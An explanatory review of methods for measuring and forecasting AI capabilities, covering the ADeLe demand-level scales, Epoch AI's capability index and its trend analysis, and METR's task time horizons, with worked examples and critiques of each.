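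Task-oriented evaluation works well for a system that does one job, because users can learn most of what they need to know from its performance on a good sample of that job. It works less well for general-purpose models, because nobody can test them on every task people will give them, and real problems may be much easier or harder than the test items.

Ability-oriented evaluation requires a list of abilities. Psychology offers several lists, but they include some abilities, such as working memory and processing speed, that are not very informative about AI systems. In 2019 Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed 14 general abilities drawn from research on humans, other animals and AI. Another team then wrote a rubric for each ability and used it to judge whether job tasks and AI benchmarks required that ability. These yes-or-no judgements cannot distinguish simple addition from an olympiad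 proof, since both require quantitative reasoning.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) replaced these judgements with numerical levels. Their method is called ADeLe, from "annotated demand levels". They published a revised version under the same title in *Nature* in April 2026.

### From questions to an ability profile

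ADeLe has 18 scales. The team took the seven abilities in the older list that apply to text and split some of them, which gave eleven scales, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, verbal comprehension and mind modelling (working out what other people believe or want). Five more scales cover kinds of knowledge, from natural science to everyday facts.

The last two scales measure other sources of difficulty. Atypicality is how unlikely the item, or something like it, is to have appeared in books or on the internet. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to complete the item. An exercise with ten simple additions has more volume than one with a single addition but demands no more quantitative reasoning. A separate number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75 percent for a question with four options.

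Each scale has a rubric with levels from 0 to 5+. A demand level is a rating of how much of a given ability an item requires. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. To make the scales comparable, the team used a rule of thumb: in 95 percent of random groups of 10ˡ people, at least one person should be able to solve an item of level l. If a share p of people can solve it, this means

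1 − (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.95, where N = 10ˡ

so p is about 3/N. Roughly three people in 1,000 could solve a level-3 item, and three in 100,000 a level-5 item. The team wrote the rubrics with this rule in mind, but did not calibrate them by giving the items to groups of that size.

The team then collected 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, most of them from papers at the main AI conferences of 2024. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, supplied about a third of the items. OpenAI's GPT-4o read each item with each rubric, reasoned step by step and chose a level, which produced 289,944 ratings.

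To measure a model, researchers run it on all the items and plot its success rate against the demand level, one ability at a time. A model may fail an easy logic item because the item also requires advanced chemistry. The plot for each ability therefore leaves out any item that has a higher demand on another scale. The researchers then fit an S-shaped curve:

success rate at level d = 1 / (1 + exp[k(d − a)])

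Here k is the steepness of the curve and a is the model's ability, the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 4 can therefore solve only half of level-4 items. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge.

A hypothetical model with an ability of 4 and a k of 1.1 shows how ability differs from an average score. The model solves 90 percent of items at level 2, 75 percent at level 3, 50 percent at level 4 and 25 percent at level 5. It scores 82 percent on a test with 80 items at level 2 and 20 at level 4, but 38 percent on a test with 20 items at level 2 and 80 at level 5, even though its ability is 4 in both cases.

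The last step compares a model's abilities with an item's demands. Zhou and colleagues give an example with four abilities.

| Ability | System's level | Item's demand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | +2 |

They predict that the system will fail, because its second ability is too low. The comparison also suggests that a system with more of the second ability, or an item that requires less of it, would change the outcome.

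This prediction assumes that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. The team also tried a formula that relaxes this assumption. It uses the curve above, with k set to 1, to turn each difference into a probability, then takes the geometric mean. For the four abilities in the example, the probabilities are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88, and their geometric mean is 0.52. The formula gives about even odds of success on an item that the simple comparison counts as a clear failure.

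### How this differs from item response theory

Item response theory, a standard method in educational testing, uses almost the same curve. It also places people and items on one scale and predicts success from the gap between ability and difficulty. It differs in where the difficulties come from, because it estimates them together with the abilities from a table of who answered which items correctly. An item is therefore difficult if few test-takers solved it.

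The estimates therefore depend on who took the test and which items it contained. This causes few problems with human test-takers, whose abilities change little from year to year, but AI models improve so quickly that the estimates may need revision with every new generation. Related methods have the same weakness. One analysis of language models found three underlying abilities, and a few months later another found only one. Zhou and colleagues attribute this discrepancy mainly to the different models in each sample.

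ADeLe rates an item's difficulty from its text, so researchers can estimate a model's abilities from that model's results alone. They can also rate items that no model has attempted, which standard item response theory can't do. For forecasters, the main advantage is that a measurement from 2024 should still be valid when models from 2026 are added.

But the scales are not completely independent of the battery. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that how they select items for each curve depends on which demands tend to occur together. The levels also depend on the model that does the rating. Predictions were almost as good when the team replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3, but somewhat worse with a much smaller Llama model. Anyone who extends the battery with a new rater would need to check that a 4 still represents the same level of demand.

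### Checking the ratings

Five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 items, with three people per item, and then discussed their larger disagreements. The team measured agreement with an index that is 0 for random ratings and 1 for identical ones. The raters agreed with one another at 0.83 before the discussion, and GPT-4o agreed with their final ratings at 0.86. Agreement was lowest for knowledge of applied science, at 0.75.

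Researchers usually consider agreement values above 0.7 good, but raters can still differ considerably at those values. On a six-level scale, two raters who typically differ by about one level would have an agreement value of 0.86. For a question about the results of fertilization, the human raters chose level 0 for knowledge of applied science, while GPT-4o chose level 4. Errors like this partly cancel out when researchers estimate an ability from thousands of items, but they make predictions about single items less reliable. People who did not help develop the rubrics might also agree less often.

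### What common benchmarks demand

The ratings can be used to check the construct validity of benchmarks. Some of the 20 benchmarks depend heavily on abilities other than the one they are meant to test. For example, questions from a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also require considerable amounts of most other abilities. Several tests of reasoning about time cover too narrow a range of difficulty to measure much progress.

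For the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues also rated well-known benchmarks that people cite as evidence for or against reasoning in language models.

| Benchmark | Demand for reasoning | What else makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Low | Very little |
| Math-500 | Mostly levels 2 and 3 | Knowledge of mathematics |
| GPQA Diamond | Around level 3 | Expert scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH, easy part | Around level 3, some level 4 | Knowledge of mathematics, unfamiliar problems |
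| OlymMATH, hard part | Mostly level 4 | Knowledge of mathematics, unfamiliar problems |
| US Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | Levels 4 and 5 | Long proofs, knowledge of mathematics |

A 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scores close to 100 percent on GSM8K, 61.8 percent on the easy part of OlymMATH and 13.3 percent on the hard part. One could use these results to argue either that the model can reason or that it can't. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) summarizes the team's conclusion that AI can reason, but only up to a point.

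This helps forecasters see which ability a benchmark's scores are likely to track. A rising score on GPQA Diamond, for instance, may mostly reflect better scientific knowledge. Someone who wants to forecast reasoning would do better to follow scores on items that demand a lot of reasoning and little else, although Zhou and colleagues found only a few such items in their battery.

Some of these verdicts depend on how the rubrics define reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed 2025 paper, reported that models failed at puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi once they became large enough, and presented this as a sign that the models couldn't really reason. Zhou and colleagues reply that larger puzzles mainly add volume, while the demand for reasoning stays at intermediate levels. But a critic could object that keeping track of a plan over hundreds of moves is itself a form of reasoning.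 The ratings can't settle this disagreement, because the rubrics define the extra length as volume.

### Fifteen models compared

The team tested six OpenAI models, five Llama models and four small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Their overall scores on the battery ranged from 10 percent for OpenAI's Babbage-002 to 84 percent for o1.

Knowledge depended mostly on model size, and small models scored well below the largest ones. Training models to reason improved other abilities, especially logical and quantitative reasoning, abstraction and picking out relevant information. It also seemed to improve mind modelling, but only about 300 items contributed to that estimate.

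Gains from model size shrank among the largest models. Llama's overall score rose from 22 percent with 1 billion parameters to 65 percent with 90 billion, but only to 68 percent with 405 billion. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in nearly all the separate abilities and in the DeepSeek family. The largest Llama model belongs to a slightly older version than the other four, which may partly explain why the last gain was small.

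### Predicting success on single items

The team made its main predictions with a separate statistical predictor for each of the 15 models, not with the ability profiles. Each predictor learned from its model's past results how an item's 19 ratings relate to success.

The team judged these predictors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item that the model solved than to a randomly chosen item that it failed. Guessing yields 0.5, and a predictor that always ranks the solved item higher gets 1.

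The team tested the predictor in three increasingly difficult settings. It predicted results on new items from tasks it had already seen, then on tasks missing from its training data, and finally on whole benchmarks missing from that data. The team compared ADeLe with two other predictors. One was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question. The other used word embeddings, which are numerical representations of the words in a question. The *Nature* supplement adds a much simpler alternative, in which GPT-4o rates the overall difficulty of each question from 1 to 5.

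| Predictor | Familiar material | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones. The first three rows come from the 2025 preprint. The *Nature* version gives 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747 for ADeLe, so the results barely changed. The labels for new tasks and new benchmarks seem to be swapped in two captions in its supplement.

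ADeLe does no better than the fine-tuned Llama on familiar material, but it loses less accuracy when the material is new. It also gives more realistic probabilities. On new benchmarks, its predicted success rates were off by an average of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama. Realistic probabilities matter for predicting a total score, because errors in them carry over to the total even if the predictor ranks the items well.

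On new benchmarks, the single difficulty rating achieves about four fifths of ADeLe's advantage over guessing and slightly outperforms the fine-tuned Llama. ADeLe's 18 separate scales improve predictions further and help explain why a model fails. But a forecaster who only wants to know whether a model will solve an unfamiliar item can get most of the predictive benefit from the single rating.

Some of ADeLe's predictive power also has little to do with cognitive abilities. A predictor that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability reached 0.742 on familiar material and 0.644 on new benchmarks. The geometric-mean formula, which uses the ability profiles but needs no trained predictor, reached 0.738.

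Predictions for new benchmarks were worst for some of the models that resemble today's best systems.

| Model | Familiar material | New tasks | New benchmarks | Fine-tuned Llama on new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.882 | 0.852 | 0.826 | 0.740 |
| o1 | 0.853 | 0.811 | 0.710 | 0.704 |

ADeLe's lead over the fine-tuned Llama on new benchmarks almost disappears for o1, a reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the battery has too few items hard enough for strong models and that its benchmarks cover too few combinations of demands. Both explanations are plausible and could be tested with a larger battery.

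*ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the organisations behind the research, reports a more impressive figure of about 88 percent accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o do on unfamiliar tasks. This is close to GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar material, but AUROC and accuracy are different measures. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, and it can be high even if a predictor has learned nothing about the items. For example, o1 solved 84 percent of the battery, so predicting success on every item would give 84 percent accuracy but an AUROC of only 0.5.

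### Whether the scales saturate

Zhou and colleagues write that their scales do not saturate. Unlike a percentage, a demand level has no upper limit, so researchers can always add harder items. Weaker models would fail nearly all of the new items, so their estimated abilities would hardly change. This is a convincing argument about the scales.

The ADeLe battery's rubrics stop at 5+, so an item slightly above level 5 and one far beyond it get the same rating. The number of items at that level also varies widely across abilities, with 1,390 for knowledge of applied science and 699 for natural science, but only 23 for picking out relevant information, 13 for mind modelling and one for verbal expression.

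Strong models still solve many of the hardest items, so their success rate may not fall to 50 percent anywhere on the measured part of the scale. The researchers then have to extend the curve past the measured levels, and small differences in the data can greatly change where it reaches 50 percent. For example, a model might solve 95 percent of the items at level 3 and 10 of 13 items at level 5. An S-shaped curve through those two points reaches 50 percent at level 6.4. If the model solved 12 of the 13 items instead, the curve would reach 50 percent at level 15.8.

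The team limits such swings by giving less weight to levels with few items and by assuming that success falls to zero at level 20. This is sensible, but an ability above 5, which several models in the paper have, partly reflects the assumption about level 20. A forecaster should treat these values much like scores near a benchmark's ceiling.

Zhou and colleagues plan to add a second rubric that would place items rated 5+ between 5 and 10+. They also want to add harder items to a second version of the battery, including less adversarial versions of questions from Humanity's Last Exam. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by a co-author, describes extending the approach to propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

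The higher levels will be harder to define. At level 10, the rule of thumb would refer to a group of 10 billion people, which is more than are alive today. It also doesn't assign a level to problems that nobody has solved, such as those in Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark. A model that rates such problems has to estimate how much ability they require without being able to solve them.

The version published in 2026 still covers the same 15 models, the newest from around the end of 2024. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence offers the first version of the battery on the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0*, and invites other researchers to add levels, scales and results. Microsoft says that GPT-5 improves on standard models in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, but gives no ability scores for it.

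### New tasks and future models

ADeLe predicts how an already tested model will do on an item it has not attempted. Forecasters of AI progress usually want to know what future models will be able to do. Predicting that requires a trend in abilities over time, which the paper does not provide.

A single predictor for all 15 models performed about as well as the separate predictors. It received a label for the model in addition to the item's ratings, but a label is only useful if the predictor was trained on results from that model. To predict a future system's results, it would need an estimate of the system's abilities instead.

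Ability scores would be very convenient for forecasting if a trend were available. The next table uses the invented curve from above, with k = 1.1, and assumes that each successive model's ability is one level higher.

| Model's ability | Score on a level-3 test | Score on a level-5 test | Score on a level-7 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 75% | 25% | 4% |
| 5 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
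| 6 | 96% | 75% | 25% |
| 7 | 99% | 90% | 50% |

Ability rises steadily, but scores on the easiest test level off, those on the middle one climb quickly, and those on the hardest one barely change before rising sharply. These curves resemble the three shapes that Ott and colleagues found among benchmark records. Someone who saw only the level-7 scores might first conclude that progress had stalled, and later that there had been a breakthrough. A forecaster who knew the ability trend could anticipate all three curves, even if nobody had run one of the tests yet.

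The closest thing to a trend in the paper is a set of curves that plot ability against the number of parameters for five Llama models and four DeepSeek models. Abilities rise with size, but more slowly among the largest models. Forecasting from these curves would require knowing how large future models will be and assuming that developers will train them in the same way.

The paper's results cast doubt on that assumption. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model scored 75 percent on the battery, compared with 68 percent for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. A forecast from Llama's curve would have been far lower for a 32-billion-parameter model, because the curve leaves out the effect of training models to reason. Training compute would account for more of the differences between models than size does, but the paper does not relate abilities to compute.

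Comparing scores by release date would avoid some of these problems, since it reflects every source of progress at once. The paper provides only a short series of this kind. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 41 percent on the battery, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 71 percent, and the December 2024 version of o1 scored 84 percent. Three overall scores from one company are too few to establish a trend, particularly as OpenAI introduced a new kind of training between GPT-4o and o1.

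In a longer series, the ability scores of newer models could also be inflated, because the items come from public benchmarks of 2024 and these models may have seen many of them in training. The atypicality scale is meant to capture how familiar an item is, but GPT-4o's ratings can't reflect what later developers put in their training data.

The observational scaling laws that Kearns tested relate scores to a few underlying abilities, and those abilities to training compute. Zhou and colleagues note that such laws can predict the scores of new models from a known family, but only on benchmarks that were part of the analysis. ADeLe can predict scores on a new benchmark, but not for a new model. A forecaster would want to combine the two methods by projecting abilities from compute or time and then comparing them with the demands of the tasks in question. Zhou and colleagues did not try this,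 so there is no evidence yet of how accurate such forecasts would be.

Collecting the data would be fairly cheap. ADeLe has a smaller battery of 6,179 items that gives nearly the same ability profiles at about a third of the cost. Researchers could run it on each important model as it appears, together with new items at level 5 and above. They could also fill in earlier years by testing older models that developers still make available.

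## Epoch's capability index and METR's time horizon

Epoch AI and METR have each published a long series of capability measurements, which could supply the trend over time that ADeLe lacks. Epoch AI infers how hard a benchmark is from models' scores on it. METR rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it.

### Joining 38 benchmarks on one scale

Anson Ho and four colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind set out the statistics behind the Epoch Capabilities Index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible combinations, since most models have taken few of the tests. They assume that every score follows

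score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) gives the same kind of S-shaped curve as in ADeLe, with a score of 50 percent where capability equals difficulty. The slope α is high if the benchmark's items are about equally hard, because scores then climb from bottom to top over a small range of capability.

Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4.

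| Capability | Score |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2% |
| 1.45 | 10% |
| 2.00 | 50% |
| 2.55 | 90% |
| 3.00 | 98% |

Going from 10 to 90 percent on this benchmark takes 1.1 units of capability. The best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year, so the benchmark is informative for about two years. Before that nearly every model fails, and afterwards nearly every model succeeds. At this pace, a benchmark with slope α is informative for roughly 8/α years, so one with a slope of 8 is informative for only about one year.

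Researchers can put two benchmarks on the same scale if some models have taken both. Suppose both have a slope of 4, and model A scores 88 percent on the easier test and 50 percent on the harder one. A is then half a unit above the easier test and level with the harder one, so the tests are half a unit apart. Model B has taken only the harder test and scores 88 percent. That puts B half a unit above the harder test and a full unit above the easier one, where the equation predicts it would score 98 percent. Researchers can add a third test if it shares models with either of the first two. Without models like A, researchers couldn't compare B with a model that took only the easier test.

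Real scores never fit together this neatly. Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, to get enough overlap. They then had a computer search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched all the scores. The scores alone don't fix the scale, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65.

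The difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Almost all models score near zero on them, where the curve is flat, so a test of difficulty 4 gets much the same scores as one of difficulty 5. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated these difficulties. If so, using them to predict when models will master a new test would give too late a date.

### The trend to 2028

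The trend in capability is 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If the trend continues, the best model in October 2028 will have a capability of about 4.4, roughly three years' progress beyond GPT-5.

Few people have any intuition for a capability of 4.4, so Ho and colleagues also convert it into METR's unit:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

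The formula gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours. For October 2028, the paper reports 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be 168-hour weeks, because the formula converts a capability of 4.4 into about 1,900 hours, close to one person's working year.

The conversion is much less reliable than the trend. The researchers fitted it to a random 60 percent of the models that METR had tested, and it accounted for 85 percent of the variation among the rest. But two quantities that both rise over time will correlate anyway. The random split also tests the conversion only on models from the same period, and it has never been tested on a model far beyond the data. Small errors in C matter too, because C is in the exponent. Raising it by 0.1 lengthens the predicted horizon by 45 percent.

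To test the trend, the researchers extended the line of record models up to the start of September 2024 and compared this forecast with the following year's results. The forecast was slightly too low. They had chosen the cutoff as the worst case for a straight line, just before reasoning models appeared, and every model that set a record after it was a reasoning model. A small miss under those conditions is encouraging, but this was one forecast over a single year, and the 2028 extrapolation covers three.

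### Looking for an acceleration

To test whether progress has sped up, Ho and colleagues fit two straight lines to the record models, one before and one after a break, and estimate the date of the break from the data. They count an acceleration as detected if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first. On the real data, the break falls in April 2024. The slope rises from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just under their threshold.

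The date of the April 2024 break is weak evidence about what caused the acceleration. It is about five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which could mean that something else started the acceleration. But if reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as faster growth, the best fit of two connected lines would also put the break somewhat before the jump.

To test the method on data with a known answer, the researchers also simulated hundreds of models and 30 benchmarks, scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and doubled the speed of progress partway through. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two or three months. When they kept the speed constant, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38 percent of cases on average, and in up to 54 percent under the worst conditions.

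So many false alarms greatly reduce what an alarm is worth. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that progress has recently doubled in speed, and the method never misses a real doubling. After an alarm, the chance rises only to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) ≈ 23 percent

The paper accordingly recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate and combining it with other evidence.

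Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds evidence that progress accelerated in 2024. It compares eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fits each curve to earlier results and tests how well it predicts later ones, mainly six months ahead. On the capability index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models worked best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models.

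For a fourth measure, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2, a single straight line fits best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training. The data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so they could miss a real change of pace. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so companies can train models by trial and error. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have accelerated.

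Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines. The data therefore support faster progress after 2024 but do not show which curve to extend, and that choice greatly affects forecasts several years ahead.

### One number for many abilities

The most obvious objection to the index is that no single number can describe a model that is good at some things and bad at others. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models tend to show the reverse. In a separate analysis of nearly the same data, Epoch AI found a second dimension, which it called "Claudiness", that combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

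Ho and colleagues accept this but reply that, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, one number accounts for an average of 81 percent of the variation between models. That is good enough for forecasting general progress. It is less suited to forecasting one ability, or scores on a new benchmark that few models have been tested on. For those cases, they suggest that extending the benchmark's own curve may work better.

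The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two halves would double its weight, although the questions would be the same. To see how much the selection matters, the researchers refitted the model 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks. The median trend was 0.54 units a year, and 95 percent of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64, so the trend doesn't depend on any small group of benchmarks. But every subset came from the same collection, which leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so the refits can't show how the trend would change if the collection included kinds of work that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

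A related worry is that companies train for the benchmarks they advertise. The researchers compared nine benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported with ten that they had not, all from 2024 or later. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two to three months of progress. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few benchmarks, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

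The hardest objection is that existing measures lack a consistent unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about the speed of AI progress need a scale like Celsius, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. With existing measures, we can usually tell which of two models is better but not by how much, so we can't say whether progress is accelerating.

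Ho and colleagues answer that many uses of the scale don't need an intuitive unit. To calculate algorithmic efficiency, for instance, researchers only have to know that two models are equally capable. That is a fair reply for efficiency, but measuring acceleration requires a scale with equal steps. The equation gives some reason to treat the steps as equal, because on any given benchmark the same gain in capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, whether the model is weak or strong. With a slope of 4, an extra 0.1 units multiplies the odds by about 1.5. But this follows from the S-shaped curve the researchers assumed. When they replaced it with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, the fit was just as good, so the scores alone don't determine which spacing is right.

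### The index in November 2026

The public index applies the same method to newer data and uses a larger scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If the 130 is for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one unit in the paper equals roughly 24 points. The paper's trend of 0.55 units a year is then about 13 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI later calculated.

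Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174 on Epoch's capability index, according to that week's issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, by GPT-6 Astra. A forecast that added 14 points a year to GPT-5's score from August 2025 would have given about 168 by then. The new record came about five months earlier than that forecast implied, and the average rate over the 15 months was about 19 points a year.

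GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in September and later became 169. A score can change even if the model doesn't, because new results on one benchmark shift the estimated difficulties of others, and so the estimated capabilities of models tested on them. Forecasters should therefore take all the scores in a series from the same version of the index. Comparing September's 166 with November's 174 would overstate the gap between the two models by three points.

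METR has investigated whether the faster pace comes from AI assistance with AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI research assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's progress on the index had roughly doubled. Outsiders can't check much of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

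A model with a record score can still do disappointing office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### Rating tasks by human time

METR avoids some of these problems by judging a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

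| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a financial testing tool run 30 times as fast | 8 hours |

METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's rating is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so one very slow person has little influence on it. Twenty-one tasks had no human times, so METR's researchers estimated how long they would take.

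AI agents then made about eight attempts at each task, and the researchers counted each attempt as a success or a failure. For every agent they fitted the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, and β the steepness of the curve. The 50 percent time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. This is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch AI's model, except that human working time takes the place of an estimated difficulty.

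OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. If β is 0.86 (with natural logarithms), such a model succeeds at 80 percent of 22-minute tasks, half of 110-minute tasks and 20 percent of nine-hour tasks. This matches Kwa and colleagues' general finding that the horizon at 80 percent reliability is a quarter to a sixth as long as that at 50 percent.

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Between GPT-2 and o3, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent interval from 166 to 240. The researchers trust this rate more than any single horizon. If they picked tasks that are easy for AI, all the horizons would be too long, but the growth from one model to the next would hardly change.

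Extending the trend line to a time horizon of one month of work (167 hours) gave a central estimate of mid-2029. Models from 2024 and 2025 had improved faster, and extending their trend gave an estimate of 2027.

### What the unit gains and what the tasks cost

A time horizon can be understood without comparing a model to others. An employer can picture a two-hour job, but not a capability of 2.65. Time horizons also have no upper limit, since there is always a longer task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives another reason to use task length: agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

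The unit is still easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon is not the time an agent can work alone, and that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it did not have an even chance on every task.

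The measurement also depends on which people are timed. When METR tried the method on problems from its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the staff who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A two-hour horizon might therefore correspond to only 7 to 24 minutes of an experienced employee's work on familiar code.

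Time estimates that assume the wrong kind of worker can even distort the trend. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis with SWE-bench Verified, whose difficulty ratings assume an engineer who already knows the code. The ratings greatly underestimated the time needed for the easiest problems, which made the weaker models' horizons too short. The horizon therefore appeared to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models of the same period on METR's own tasks.

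METR's tasks are also tidier than real jobs. Each comes with complete instructions and a program can score it, whereas real jobs involve other people, changing circumstances and unwritten goals. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 such kinds of "messiness" and found that, among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. However, models improved about as quickly on the messier half as on the tidier half, which suggests that forecasters can rely on the growth rate for messier work more than on the horizon itself.

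Newer evidence weakens that defence. According to Naam, the length of tasks that AI completes at 80 percent reliability inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend implies. This is only four months of data from one company, but if the pattern holds, the gap between time horizons on benchmarks and in office work is widening, and no fixed correction factor will convert one into the other.

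Errors in the human completion times affect METR's time horizons more than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. Accounting for failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check did not test for one possible bias. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and this could change the doubling time.

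Human time doesn't give the equal steps that Lewis asks for either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

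Some of the early growth may be largely due to this flat stretch. METR currently estimates horizons of about 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, from March 2023, and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. A modest gain in ability could have carried models across most of that range. The horizon then doubled roughly every four months, from two hours for o3 in April 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The flat stretch can't explain this later growth, because it came on tasks where Fithian found a nearly steady relationship between human time and difficulty.

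### Running out of long tasks

Any particular set of tasks has a ceiling, though the unit may not. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had been timed on only five of those 31, and the other times are estimates. The new mix also shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

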